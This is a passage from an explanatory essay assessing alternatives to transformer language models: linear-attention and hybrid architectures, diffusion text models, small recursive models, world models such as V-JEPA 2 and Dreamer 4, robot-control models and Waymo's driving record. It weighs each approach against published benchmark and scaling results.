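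Developers often change several things at once. Moonshot AI claimed that Kimi K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, that figure combines the effects of linear attention, a new way of connecting layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. The figure alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from linear attention, which might account for most of it or almost none.

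Speed is separate from ability, and a model that generates text six times as fast may be less able. Speed is still valuable, because a cheaper method could replace LLMs at work where both are good enough. A fast model can also gain some ability by writing a longer chain of thought or making more attempts for the same money. Comparing scores at equal cost captures that benefit, which tokens per second doesn't measure.

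### State-space models and linear attention

Two families of design avoid attention's quadratic cost by keeping a memory of fixed size. A state-space model updates its state h, a list of numbers, with each new input x:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

The matrix A determines how the old state fades or changes, and B determines how the new token affects the state. In S4, these matrices are the same for every token. This allows fast parallel training, but the model must apply the same update rule to a name and a filler word. Mamba, from 2023, lets the update depend on the current token, so the model can learn to keep the name and let the filler fade.

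Linear attention arrives at something very similar from the other side. Without the softmax, attention's output is a sum of values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The model can therefore add each value and key to a single matrix S as the tokens arrive, and multiply that matrix by a query when it needs to look something up:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and yₜ = Sₜqₜ

*2Mamba2Furious* (2026) explains that Mamba-2, the 2024 version, amounts to linear attention with a decay that makes older entries count for less.

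A small example shows the weakness of a fixed memory. If each key has two numbers and each value has one, storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1) gives the memory (5, 7). Looking up (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Storing 10 under (0.6, 0.8) then changes the memory to (11, 15), and looking up (1, 0) returns 11. A memory of two numbers can hold only two independent keys, so adding the third changes the values returned for the first two.

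The delta rule reduces this error. Before storing 10, the model looks up what the memory already returns for (0.6, 0.8), which is 8.6, and adds only the missing 1.4. The memory becomes (5.84, 8.12). The new key now returns exactly 10, and the first key returns 5.84, much closer to its original value of 5. DeltaNet uses this rule, Gated DeltaNet adds a controllable decay, and Kimi Delta Attention controls that decay more finely.

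For a text of 32,000 tokens, one attention layer of a common type stores 128 mebibytes (MiB) of keys and values. A Gated DeltaNet layer of comparable size stores about 1 MiB, and this amount doesn't grow with the length of the text. But no memory of fixed size can reproduce an arbitrarily long list of unrelated facts. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports that in one-layer Mamba models, successful recall depends roughly on the product of the model's width and the size of its state, so doubling one can make up for halving the other. Developers can therefore improve recall by increasing either one, but they have to choose both before they train the model.

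*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose compute grows linearly with input length, at small sizes, from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. It reports a lower loss for xLSTM at every compute budget. Sepp Hochreiter, one of the paper's authors, co-invented the original LSTM, so independent replication would be welcome. The result also suggests that the exponent Gundlach and colleagues measured for one old LSTM may not apply to recurrent networks in general.

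Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens do not require the model to look up an exact detail from far back in the text. Benchmark results are more mixed. In the comparison by Fichtl and colleagues, the recurrent model RWKV-7, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 78.1% on a set of easy science questions, while Qwen2.5, a transformer of the same size, scored 75.5%. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, RWKV-7 scored 43.3% and Qwen2.5 scored 60.9%. The models had different training data, so architecture may not explain either difference. Among models of 14 to 70 billion parameters, the only purely sub-quadratic design in the comparison mixes recurrence with attention over a short window.

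### Hybrids

A hybrid keeps some attention layers for exact recall and uses layers that need fewer computing resources elsewhere. Jamba, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, combines attention, Mamba and a mixture of experts. For a text of 256,000 tokens, it needs 4 gigabytes to store keys and values, while a comparable transformer needs 32. At release it roughly matched Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, but in Fichtl and colleagues' table it scores 67.4% on MMLU, well behind the later transformers Llama 3.1 (79.5%) and Qwen2.5 (86.1%).

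Two newer studies compare hybrids with transformers much more carefully. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same recipe to train a hybrid and a full-attention model. The hybrid has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. They report that it did better on every task tested, including after reinforcement learning. The hybrid also cut the stored keys and values by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens in context. This is a strong result from the design's developers, though they tested it at only one large scale.

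In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, with Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid matched the transformer's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. These are compute-equivalent gains of about 2.0 and 1.5, so the gain depends on the measure even for the same two models.

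They also trained a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent network at seven sizes, from 60 million to a billion parameters, with five amounts of data for each. The curve they fitted separates model size N from the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

With all five constants free to vary, the uncertainties were too wide to separate the architectures. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a statistically clear difference. Because the exponent is so small, a 12% lower coefficient cuts the tokens needed by a factor of (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8.

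Fixing the exponents assumes that hybrids resemble P and not Q, which excludes in advance the kind of advantage the transformer had over the LSTM. The free fits show no such advantage, but they are too imprecise to rule one out. At 10²² FLOP, the projected loss is 0.04 lower for the hybrid, with a 95% interval that includes a small disadvantage. On this evidence, hybrids offer a useful saving of perhaps a factor of two, similar to a good refinement of the transformer and far smaller than the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

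One headline result from Merrill and colleagues also combines the effects of two changes, the hybrid architecture and a different method of extending the context. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0% at 64,000 tokens, while the transformer Olmo 3 scored 70.9%. With the same context-extension method as Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9%, which reduces its lead from 14 points to 6. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored slightly lower than Olmo 3.

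Merrill and colleagues have a theory of why recurrent layers help. A transformer that has to answer in a single pass cannot solve the cup-swapping problem described earlier. Their version of Gated DeltaNet multiplies its memory at each step by a matrix of the form I − 2βkkᵀ. When β approaches 1, this matrix becomes a reflection. Swapping two cups is also a reflection, so the layer can track the swaps one by one as it reads. Without the factor of 2, the update can erase an entry but cannot reverse its sign. Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 omit this factor, so they lack this ability.

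Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that language contains many small tasks, and that a network able to express more of them learns more from each token. This would explain their lower B, but so would many other differences between the layers. Fichtl and colleagues hold that sub-quadratic designs cannot express fundamentally more than transformers can. They rely on proofs about earlier state-space models, and their conclusion does not seem to apply to Gated DeltaNet with the factor of 2.

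### Returns to full attention

Some developers have tried layers that need less computation than full attention, then returned to full attention. The Chinese company MiniMax built its MiniMax-01 models with linear attention in seven of every eight layers, but in October 2025 it released MiniMax-M2 with full attention throughout. Its engineers explained that the hybrid had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. They also found that the software for running linear attention was less mature, so much of the theoretical saving in computation was lost. Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter model, from 2023, restricted attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, and the next version removed the window.

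Small tests can also hide a weakness, as they did at MiniMax. But MiniMax's experience is not equally strong evidence against every hybrid. Its linear layers faded old information at a fixed rate regardless of the text, and they had no delta rule. MiniMax also kept only half as large a share of full attention as Kimi Linear, which appeared in the same month and had results that favored hybrids.

On 2 October 2025, Fichtl and colleagues found no model known to use an alternative architecture in the top ten of Arena's leaderboards. MiniMax's hybrid was the only one in any top 30, and it appeared only on the web development leaderboard. In an update dated 13 May 2026, they reported that this had changed rapidly, with several open models with alternative architectures in the top 20 for text and some in the top five for web development. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Google's Gemma 4 mix sliding windows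 with full attention, and DeepSeek-V4 mixes sparse and compressed forms of attention.

All of these models still use attention in every layer, and a judge of the Rush–Frankle wager would be unlikely to exclude them. Kimi K3, which led the web development board that July, departs further from the transformer because most of its layers are recurrent. Moonshot AI reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which shows that developers can train such a hybrid at very large scale. The closed laboratories may be using similar layers without disclosing it, which makes the absence of a known alternative from the top ten weaker evidence than it first appears.

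Fichtl and colleagues expect hybrids to keep catching up, but they do not expect purely sub-quadratic models at the frontier in the foreseeable future. They see more potential for these models on phones and other small devices, where memory is scarce. Some groups are also making it easier to switch by converting trained transformers to recurrent designs instead of training new models from scratch.

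### Tasks that need quadratic time

Part of the case for keeping some full attention is mathematical. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, study the task of finding the two most similar documents among n. They represent each document as a list of ones and zeros that records which keywords it contains. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for a thousand documents.

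If the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no method for comparing documents can be fundamentally faster than quadratic time on all large inputs. This widely used conjecture is about logical puzzles in which each of n variables must be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. It says that when the conditions are sufficiently complex, no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. A truly sub-quadratic method for comparing documents could be used to solve these puzzles faster than the hypothesis allows. For several versions of the task, finding even an approximate answer is just as hard.

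A single attention unit with a small network before and after it can decide whether any pair of documents exceeds a given level of similarity. No amount of training can give a purely linear model this ability, so the transformer has an advantage on this task. The result is unusually strong because it covers every possible architecture.

The proof applies less broadly in practice, because it concerns the worst case and very large inputs, and the hard inputs may be rare in ordinary text. It doesn't apply to hybrids, whose attention layers still take quadratic time. It also limits a model's total computation, not what a system can achieve with help. An agent built on a linear model could write a short program that compares every pair of items, and the program would do the quadratic work with little compute. The proof is a good reason to doubt that a purely linear model will match a transformer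 at everything in a single pass, but a much weaker reason to doubt that such a model could be useful.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion models learn differently from the designs described so far, which all learn by predicting the next token. The most common kind for text hides a random share of the tokens in each training example and learns to restore them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write, it starts with every position hidden, fills in those where its predictions have the highest probability, and repeats until nothing is hidden. If it fills ten positions at a time, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 100 steps.

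This parallelism also causes errors, because the model chooses the tokens within one step independently of each other. If a sentence could equally well end with "New York" or "Los Angeles", the model might produce "New Angeles". Using more steps reduces this risk but slows generation.

*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie and others, 2024) made something close to a compute-equivalent comparison between diffusion and next-token models. Loss fell at about the same rate for both, but diffusion needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same level, so f(C), as used above, was a constant one-sixteenth. If that held at every scale, diffusion would never catch up on loss. In 2025 many of the same researchers trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and reported benchmark scores broadly comparable to those of Llama 3 8B, so the disadvantage on loss did not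 fully carry over to benchmarks.

Diffusion compares more favorably with next-token prediction when text is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai and others, 2025) reports that when models have to reuse the same text many times, diffusion eventually reaches a lower loss, given enough compute. Diffusion training hides different words on each pass, so the model gets new prediction tasks from the same passage. That makes diffusion one of the few candidates with a specific reason to do better if LLMs stalled for lack of data, though the experiments used small models.

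Commercial interest has centred on speed. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that it said generated 1,479 tokens a second. By the company's own figures, the model roughly matched the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on several coding tests but scored 40.4% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 56.5% for Flash-Lite.

### Small recursive models

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in October 2025, has only 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a separate block of working numbers. A two-layer network updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle. Reusing the same layers adds sequential steps without adding weights or writing out a chain of thought, so the number of layers doesn't limit the number of steps.

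The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Many LLMs with thousands of times as many parameters did worse at the time. Two months later, GPT-5.2 scored far higher.

The ARC Prize Foundation's study of a closely related design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, helps explain such scores. That model has 27 million parameters in two modules, which its inventors likened to slow and fast processes in the brain. When the foundation replaced the modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score changed by only a few points. Repeatedly revising the answer affected the score much more than the brain-like structure did. The model's training also included the worked examples from the test puzzles, so, unlike an LLM, it could not attempt a new puzzle without first training on that puzzle's examples.

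A compute-equivalent gain over LLMs would mean little for these models, which solve puzzles but cannot write or converse. They are decent evidence that other systems can coexist with LLMs, since a tiny specialist can do well where data are scarce and the answer has a fixed form. To learn whether the approach could replace today's LLMs, it would be worth testing the loop inside a language model, over a range of sizes wide enough to show how its benefit changes with scale.

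## Judging progress on acting in the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks the main trouble with language models is the text they learn from. If he is right, a new architecture would not restart progress. In April 2026 he called current AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants to build systems around a world model, which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he also wanted systems to have consistent memory, planning, reasoning and safety by design.

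Other people use "world model" more loosely. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that Fei-Fei Li, who founded the start-up World Labs, describes world models as learning the statistical structure of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface. A model that produces realistic scenes could do well by Li's description but still fail LeCun's if it gets the effects of actions wrong.

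### What text leaves out

The sentence "She picked up the mug" leaves out how hard she gripped it, where her fingers went and how she corrected a slip. Writers omit these details because readers already know them. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues that text is a lossy record of the world. Many different situations fit the same sentence, so more text may never be enough to determine which one the writer saw.

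Their experiment is much weaker than their argument. They wrote the rules of a new game in plain language and compared LLMs with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents won about 79% of games and the LLMs about 11%. But the agents trained inside a simulator of the game and saw its exact state, while the LLMs had only the text. The simulator was also built from the written rules, so in this case the text contained everything needed to model the world.

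LeCun often supports his case by calculating that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as the largest language models are trained on. The public text used to train a large model comes to about 3 × 10¹³ tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 bytes, which is also about 10¹⁴.

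Bytes are a poor unit for this comparison. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, so the visual data would compress enormously, whereas people have already condensed what they write. Children blind from birth also learn to talk and reason without visual data, though they have touch and hearing. And a child can choose where to look and what to push, which isn't possible with a video.

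Video models are further evidence that the amount of data is probably not what separates machines from children. Meta trained one of LeCun's designs on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, and the model is nowhere near as capable as a four-year-old. The comparison is rough because the video was low-resolution. LeCun's calculation does still show that a great deal of information about the physical world lies outside text.

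### World models that generate images

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or a software agent can move around in. It generates each frame from the earlier ones and the user's latest command. Google has published few details of the design, but most models of this kind rely on diffusion.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from examples. Here the examples are video frames, and the network also receives the earlier frames and, where available, the action that someone took. To generate a scene, it turns pure noise into a new frame over several steps, adds that frame to the earlier ones, and repeats the process for the next frame.

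Transformer reports that Genie 3's scenes last a few minutes and that an agent can walk around and jump in them but do little else. World Labs has criticised both Genie 3 and its own Real-Time Frame Model for showing "what a viewer would see, not what is." A city may look flawless from above but become incoherent when somebody tries to drive through it. This may not matter to a film-maker, but a robot that practised there would learn the wrong physics.

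### World models that predict a representation

LeCun thinks predicting every pixel wastes effort on details that are unpredictable and unnecessary. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns a video into a compact list of numbers called a representation, and the model learns to predict the representation of a missing part of the video instead of its pixels. If a ball rolls across a lawn, the model should predict the ball's path and ignore the blades of grass.

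V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is the largest published test of the idea. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on 22 million videos and images. They hid patches of each video, and the encoder E processed what remained visible, x. A second network, the predictor P, then guessed the representation of the hidden patches. The training objective was to minimise

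‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where y is the complete video, Δ tells the predictor which patches are missing, and Ē is a second copy of the encoder that supplies the right answers. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean adding up the absolute differences. If the correct representation of a patch is (0.8, 0.1) and the predictor gives (0.6, 0.2), the loss is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

A model can minimize this objective without learning anything. If the encoder represented every video as (0, 0), the predictor could output (0, 0) every time and the loss would be zero. Researchers call this collapse. Models that generate pixels avoid it because their targets are real images, which the network cannot change.

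V-JEPA 2 has two safeguards against collapse. The first is the stop-gradient, written "sg" in the formula, which keeps training from adjusting Ē to make the targets easier to predict. The second is that the weights of Ē slowly follow those of E as a running average, moving, for instance, a thousandth of the way at each step. Collapse would still give a perfect score, but training does not usually lead to it. LeCun and Randall Balestriero have since proposed LeJEPA, a version that adds a penalty to force the representations to spread out.

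The resulting encoder is good at recognising motion. On Something-Something v2, a test of fine-grained actions such as moving or covering an object, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%, against 69.7% for the video model InternVideo2. It also beat a system built on an LLM at predicting what a cook would do a second later. But increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos raised its average score on six recognition tests by only one percentage point.

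*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats JEPA as a shift from generative to predictive learning. The training objective changes, but the encoder and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are still transformers. Meta's researchers attached the encoder to an LLM to answer questions about videos and got some of the best results for a model of that size. JEPA could therefore improve LLMs instead of replacing them.

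### How a robot plans with V-JEPA 2

A model trained only on ordinary video can predict what tends to happen next, but not what a particular action would cause. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The recordings included the gripper's position, so the predictor could learn how each movement changed the scene. They named the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

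To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns this photograph and the current camera image into representations z_g and z. The planner then looks for the action a that minimises

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where s is the position of the gripper. In words, it looks for the movement whose predicted outcome most resembles the goal.

Suppose the gripper has to move 10 cm to the left. The planner draws 800 random movements and predicts the result of each. A movement of 8 cm to the left scores much better than a movement to the right. The planner keeps the best candidates, draws 800 more near them, and does this ten times. The robot carries out the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again. Planning each movement takes about 16 seconds, so the 18 movements of a pick-and-place task need nearly five minutes of computation.

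Meta's researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot-control model from 2024 that learned by imitating demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
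| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the 80% success rate for placing a cup has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%, still well above Octo's score. The lower scores for grasping look odd, since picking something up includes grasping it. This may be because the robot got three goal images for pick-and-place and only one for grasping.

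A person also did much of the planning by choosing goal images that had the robot first hold the cup and then bring it near its destination. Without these images, the robot would have to plan much further ahead, and its predictions get worse with each step. *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?* (Triggs, 2026) mentions October 2026 research on H-JEPA, a hierarchical version meant to plan further ahead. In the cup experiment, the researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

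Assran and colleagues also compared their model with a version of Nvidia's video generator Cosmos that they had adapted to robot control. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. They take this as support for planning in an abstract representation. But Cosmos was not designed for fast control, and a newer generative model is much faster, so the result may reflect the limits of Cosmos more than a general weakness in planning by predicting pixels.

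### Dreamer 4

The newer model, Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft without practicing in the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its three-stage training, which used 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions.

1. One network learned to compress frames and rebuild them, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's action.
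2. The second network also learned to predict which action a contractor would take for a given task, and whether the task would succeed.
3. The agent practised inside the model's own predictions. Reinforcement learning made actions more likely if the model predicted that they would lead to success.

Dreamer 4 predicts a compressed representation of each frame rather than raw pixels, but the representation has to be good enough to rebuild the image, which JEPA does not require. Dreamer 4 needs four clean-up steps per frame, compared with 64 or more for a typical diffusion model, and produces 21 frames a second on one chip.

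The hardest task was to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and obtained a diamond in seven games (0.7%). The iron pickaxe is the tool for mining diamonds, so the agent obtained a diamond in only about one in 40 of the games in which it made that pickaxe.

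Seven diamonds in a thousand hours is a poor result by human standards. An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had already learned to find diamonds by playing Minecraft, and every agent trained on the game found them within 100 million steps. A robot can't safely go through that much trial and error in someone's kitchen, which is why learning from recordings alone matters.

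The comparison with an LLM is more informative. Hafner and colleagues trained Gemma 3, a Google language model that can process images, to imitate the same contractors, and it made the iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Dreamer 4's network did better than Gemma even before practising in imagination, when both simply imitated people. That suggests that predicting video is better preparation for this kind of control than learning from text and images. But the test favours Dreamer 4, because it had already trained on Minecraft, while Gemma had trained on much broader data.

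Dreamer 4 also needed few recorded actions. When the researchers removed the actions from all but 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, its predictions were 85% as good as with all the actions on one measure of image quality and just as good on another. If this carries over to the real world, models could learn most of the physics from ordinary video and need scarce robot data only to connect that knowledge to a particular machine, which is also the hope behind V-JEPA 2. Dreamer 4's result comes from a game with simple and perfectly regular physics. Hafner and colleagues also trained it on video of robots, and people could steer a simulated arm to lift objects, but it has not controlled a real one. Its memory also lasts only 9.6 seconds.

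### Robot-control models that start from an LLM

Developers build the most capable robot-control models by taking a language model that can already process images and training it further on recordings of people operating robots, so that it learns to produce movements. These are usually called vision-language-action models. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time on objects, backgrounds and settings that were not in its robot data, compared with 32% for a predecessor that was not built on such a language model.

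In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence had its model π0.5 clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model, which is based on PaliGemma, a small Google model for text and images, first writes the next step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then generates the movements. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other kinds of robot and the web. The housework data amounted to only about 400 hours, from about 100 homes. With that many homes in the data, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had trained in that home.

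That last result is probably the best evidence so far that such robots can generalise, though it comes from the developer. Results in other tests have been weaker. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials with the company's earlier model, π0, which got about 40% of the way through its tasks on average. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 long simulated household tasks, the winning entry was built on π0.5 and scored 26%, with credit for partly finished tasks.

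By late 2025 Physical Intelligence had a version of its robot model that improved through practice, and practice roughly halved its failure rate on the hardest tasks. In January 2026 the robot company Figure showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for about four minutes without help, but a single successful run is little evidence of how often the robot fails.

These robots' origin in language models matters a great deal for the forecast. If π0.5's successors start doing useful housework, machine learning will have produced something new and valuable, but not independently of LLMs. The wording proposed earlier for the coexistence claim requires a system to keep its advantage when testers remove any LLM inside it. A vision-language-action model would very likely fail that test. V-JEPA 2-AC would pass, but it has only moved cups and boxes around a table.

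If LLMs stopped improving, robotics would slow less than its use of LLMs suggests. π0.5 took from PaliGemma mainly an ability to recognise objects and follow instructions, and it learned how to move by training on robot data. Developers could go on collecting that data and using it to train robot models built on existing LLMs.

### Driving

Self-driving cars are the clearest example of machine learning already acting in the physical world at scale. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer.

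In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than people would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

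These effects are large, and the claims data make it unlikely that they result from how Waymo counts crashes. But they apply to the places where Waymo chooses to drive, with detailed maps and remote staff who can advise a car that gets stuck. Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles to show how its cars affect the risk of death. Americans drive about 80 million miles per road death, so average drivers would have had only two or three deaths over Waymo's total mileage. The cars also still mishandle some rare situations. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

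Waymo also shows how long it can take to get from impressive early demonstrations to a public service. Google started the project in 2009 and opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Most of those 11 years went into handling rare events. Housework may be easier in one way, since a robot that drops a towel can try again, but it is harder in another, because the robot has to touch nearly everything rather than avoid contact as a car does.

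The two kinds of work are starting to share methods. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator, built on Genie 3, that generates camera and lidar data for events its cars rarely encounter, such as a tornado. A world model can be useful for testing a self-driving car even if it would be too unreliable to drive one.

### Whether language models form world models unaided

LeCun's argument would be much weaker if models that only predict tokens also learned how the world works. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using the board game Othello. They trained a small GPT on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of squares, not the board or the rules. The move the model rated most likely was legal 99.99% of the time.

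Memorization could not explain this, because the model still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on the full range of games when the researchers left every game with a particular one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data. They also trained a small network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the numbers inside the model. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on an untrained model. When the researchers altered those numbers so that the probe's output changed from a white disc to a black one, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that the model had a representation of the board and used it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models and reached the same conclusion.

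People usually contrast this study with *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The models nearly always predicted a legal turn, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But when the researchers forced a random detour at 1% of turns, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. A map reconstructed from another model's routes contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers.

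That other model had trained on random walks through the city, and it coped with detours far better, still completing 97% of journeys when half the turns were random. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map of the city inside it (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited those numbers to move the taxi to another intersection, the model usually chose the right turn for the new position.

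The model failed because it lost its place on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On long journeys, which were rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens until a similar pattern replaces it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Vafa and colleagues were therefore wrong to infer from this model's routes that it had no coherent map.

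They were right about the models trained on sensible routes. A model of the same size trained on near-shortest routes passed the same test for only 17.1% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues found a similar split in Othello, where the model trained on random games kept playing legally after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed at once. The random data sets were also much larger, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

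The two studies agree more than their reputations suggest. Token prediction can produce a good world model when the data cover what happens after unusual actions as well as sensible ones. Ordinary text probably resembles the shortest routes, since people mostly write about doing things the normal way. Reinforcement learning gives current LLMs experience of unusual actions and their consequences, but mainly inside computers.

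Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, an idea close to JEPA. Beckmann and colleagues recovered 94.8% of Manhattan's street connections from such a model, compared with 81.9% from an ordinary model of the same size. If this works in large models, developers could add the useful part of LeCun's proposal to LLMs without abandoning text.

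Neither Othello nor the taxi routes can show whether an LLM could learn to handle a cup. A list of moves determines the whole Othello board and a list of turns determines where the taxi is, but no amount of ordinary prose determines how hard to squeeze the cup.

### What would count as arrival

Tidying a room can easily involve ten separate actions. If each one succeeds 95% of the time and the robot can't recover from a mistake, it finishes the job only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per action it finishes about 90% of the time. A success rate that looks good in a laboratory can therefore be useless in a home, and a test should score whole jobs:

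> Will a robot complete at least 90% of 500 ordinary household jobs by 31 December 2030, with ten jobs in each of 50 homes that neither it nor its developer has seen? The robot must work without remote control, take no more than three times as long as the resident, and cause damage in no more than five jobs.

Residents choose the jobs from a list that the testers keep secret until the day of the test, and the testers do not work for any robot maker. Having 50 homes matters more than having 500 jobs, because a robot that fails once in a dark kitchen will probably fail there again. The testers should also record whether the control model began as an LLM, to learn which method led to any success.

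No published result comes close to this. LeCun said at Brown that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Household work requires much less than human-level intelligence, but his remark does not suggest that he expects his own approach to produce results quickly.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to build world models that predict the effects of actions of any kind, including office work. It has raised money without any plan for revenue, and the best evidence for its approach is still V-JEPA 2, which he and his colleagues built at Meta. World Labs is further along commercially. Since November 2025 it has offered Marble, which turns text or pictures into three-dimensional scenes that users can explore and edit. Marble is useful to designers and game studios, but it isn't evidence that a robot could act on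 what the model has learned.

The head of Odyssey, another start-up in the field, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-2's successor was about a hundred times larger and was trained on far more text, which already existed and only had to be collected. The best data for world models would be first-person video of ordinary chores, but so little of it exists that companies are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

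## Judging progress on learning from experience

Companies pay for so much footage of chores because machines need far more examples than people do. Someone who starts work in an unfamiliar kitchen learns where things go within days and still remembers a month later. This takes two abilities that people often confuse. Continual learning means continuing to learn after deployment and retaining what is learned without losing older skills. Sample efficiency means reaching a given level of skill from little data or experience.

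A system can learn continually without being able to learn from a few examples, and the reverse is also true. A shopping site's recommender that updates its weights every few minutes learns continually, but it needs millions of clicks. An LLM can pick up the rules of a new card game from a few examples in its prompt, but it doesn't retain them for the next conversation. Progress on one ability is therefore weak evidence of progress on the other.

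### A learner driver's 50 hours

A writer for Transformer logged 50 hours of supervised driving in Florida before qualifying for a driving licence. Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, the year they began carrying the public without a driver. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 800,000 hours, or 16,000 times as much practice as the writer had.

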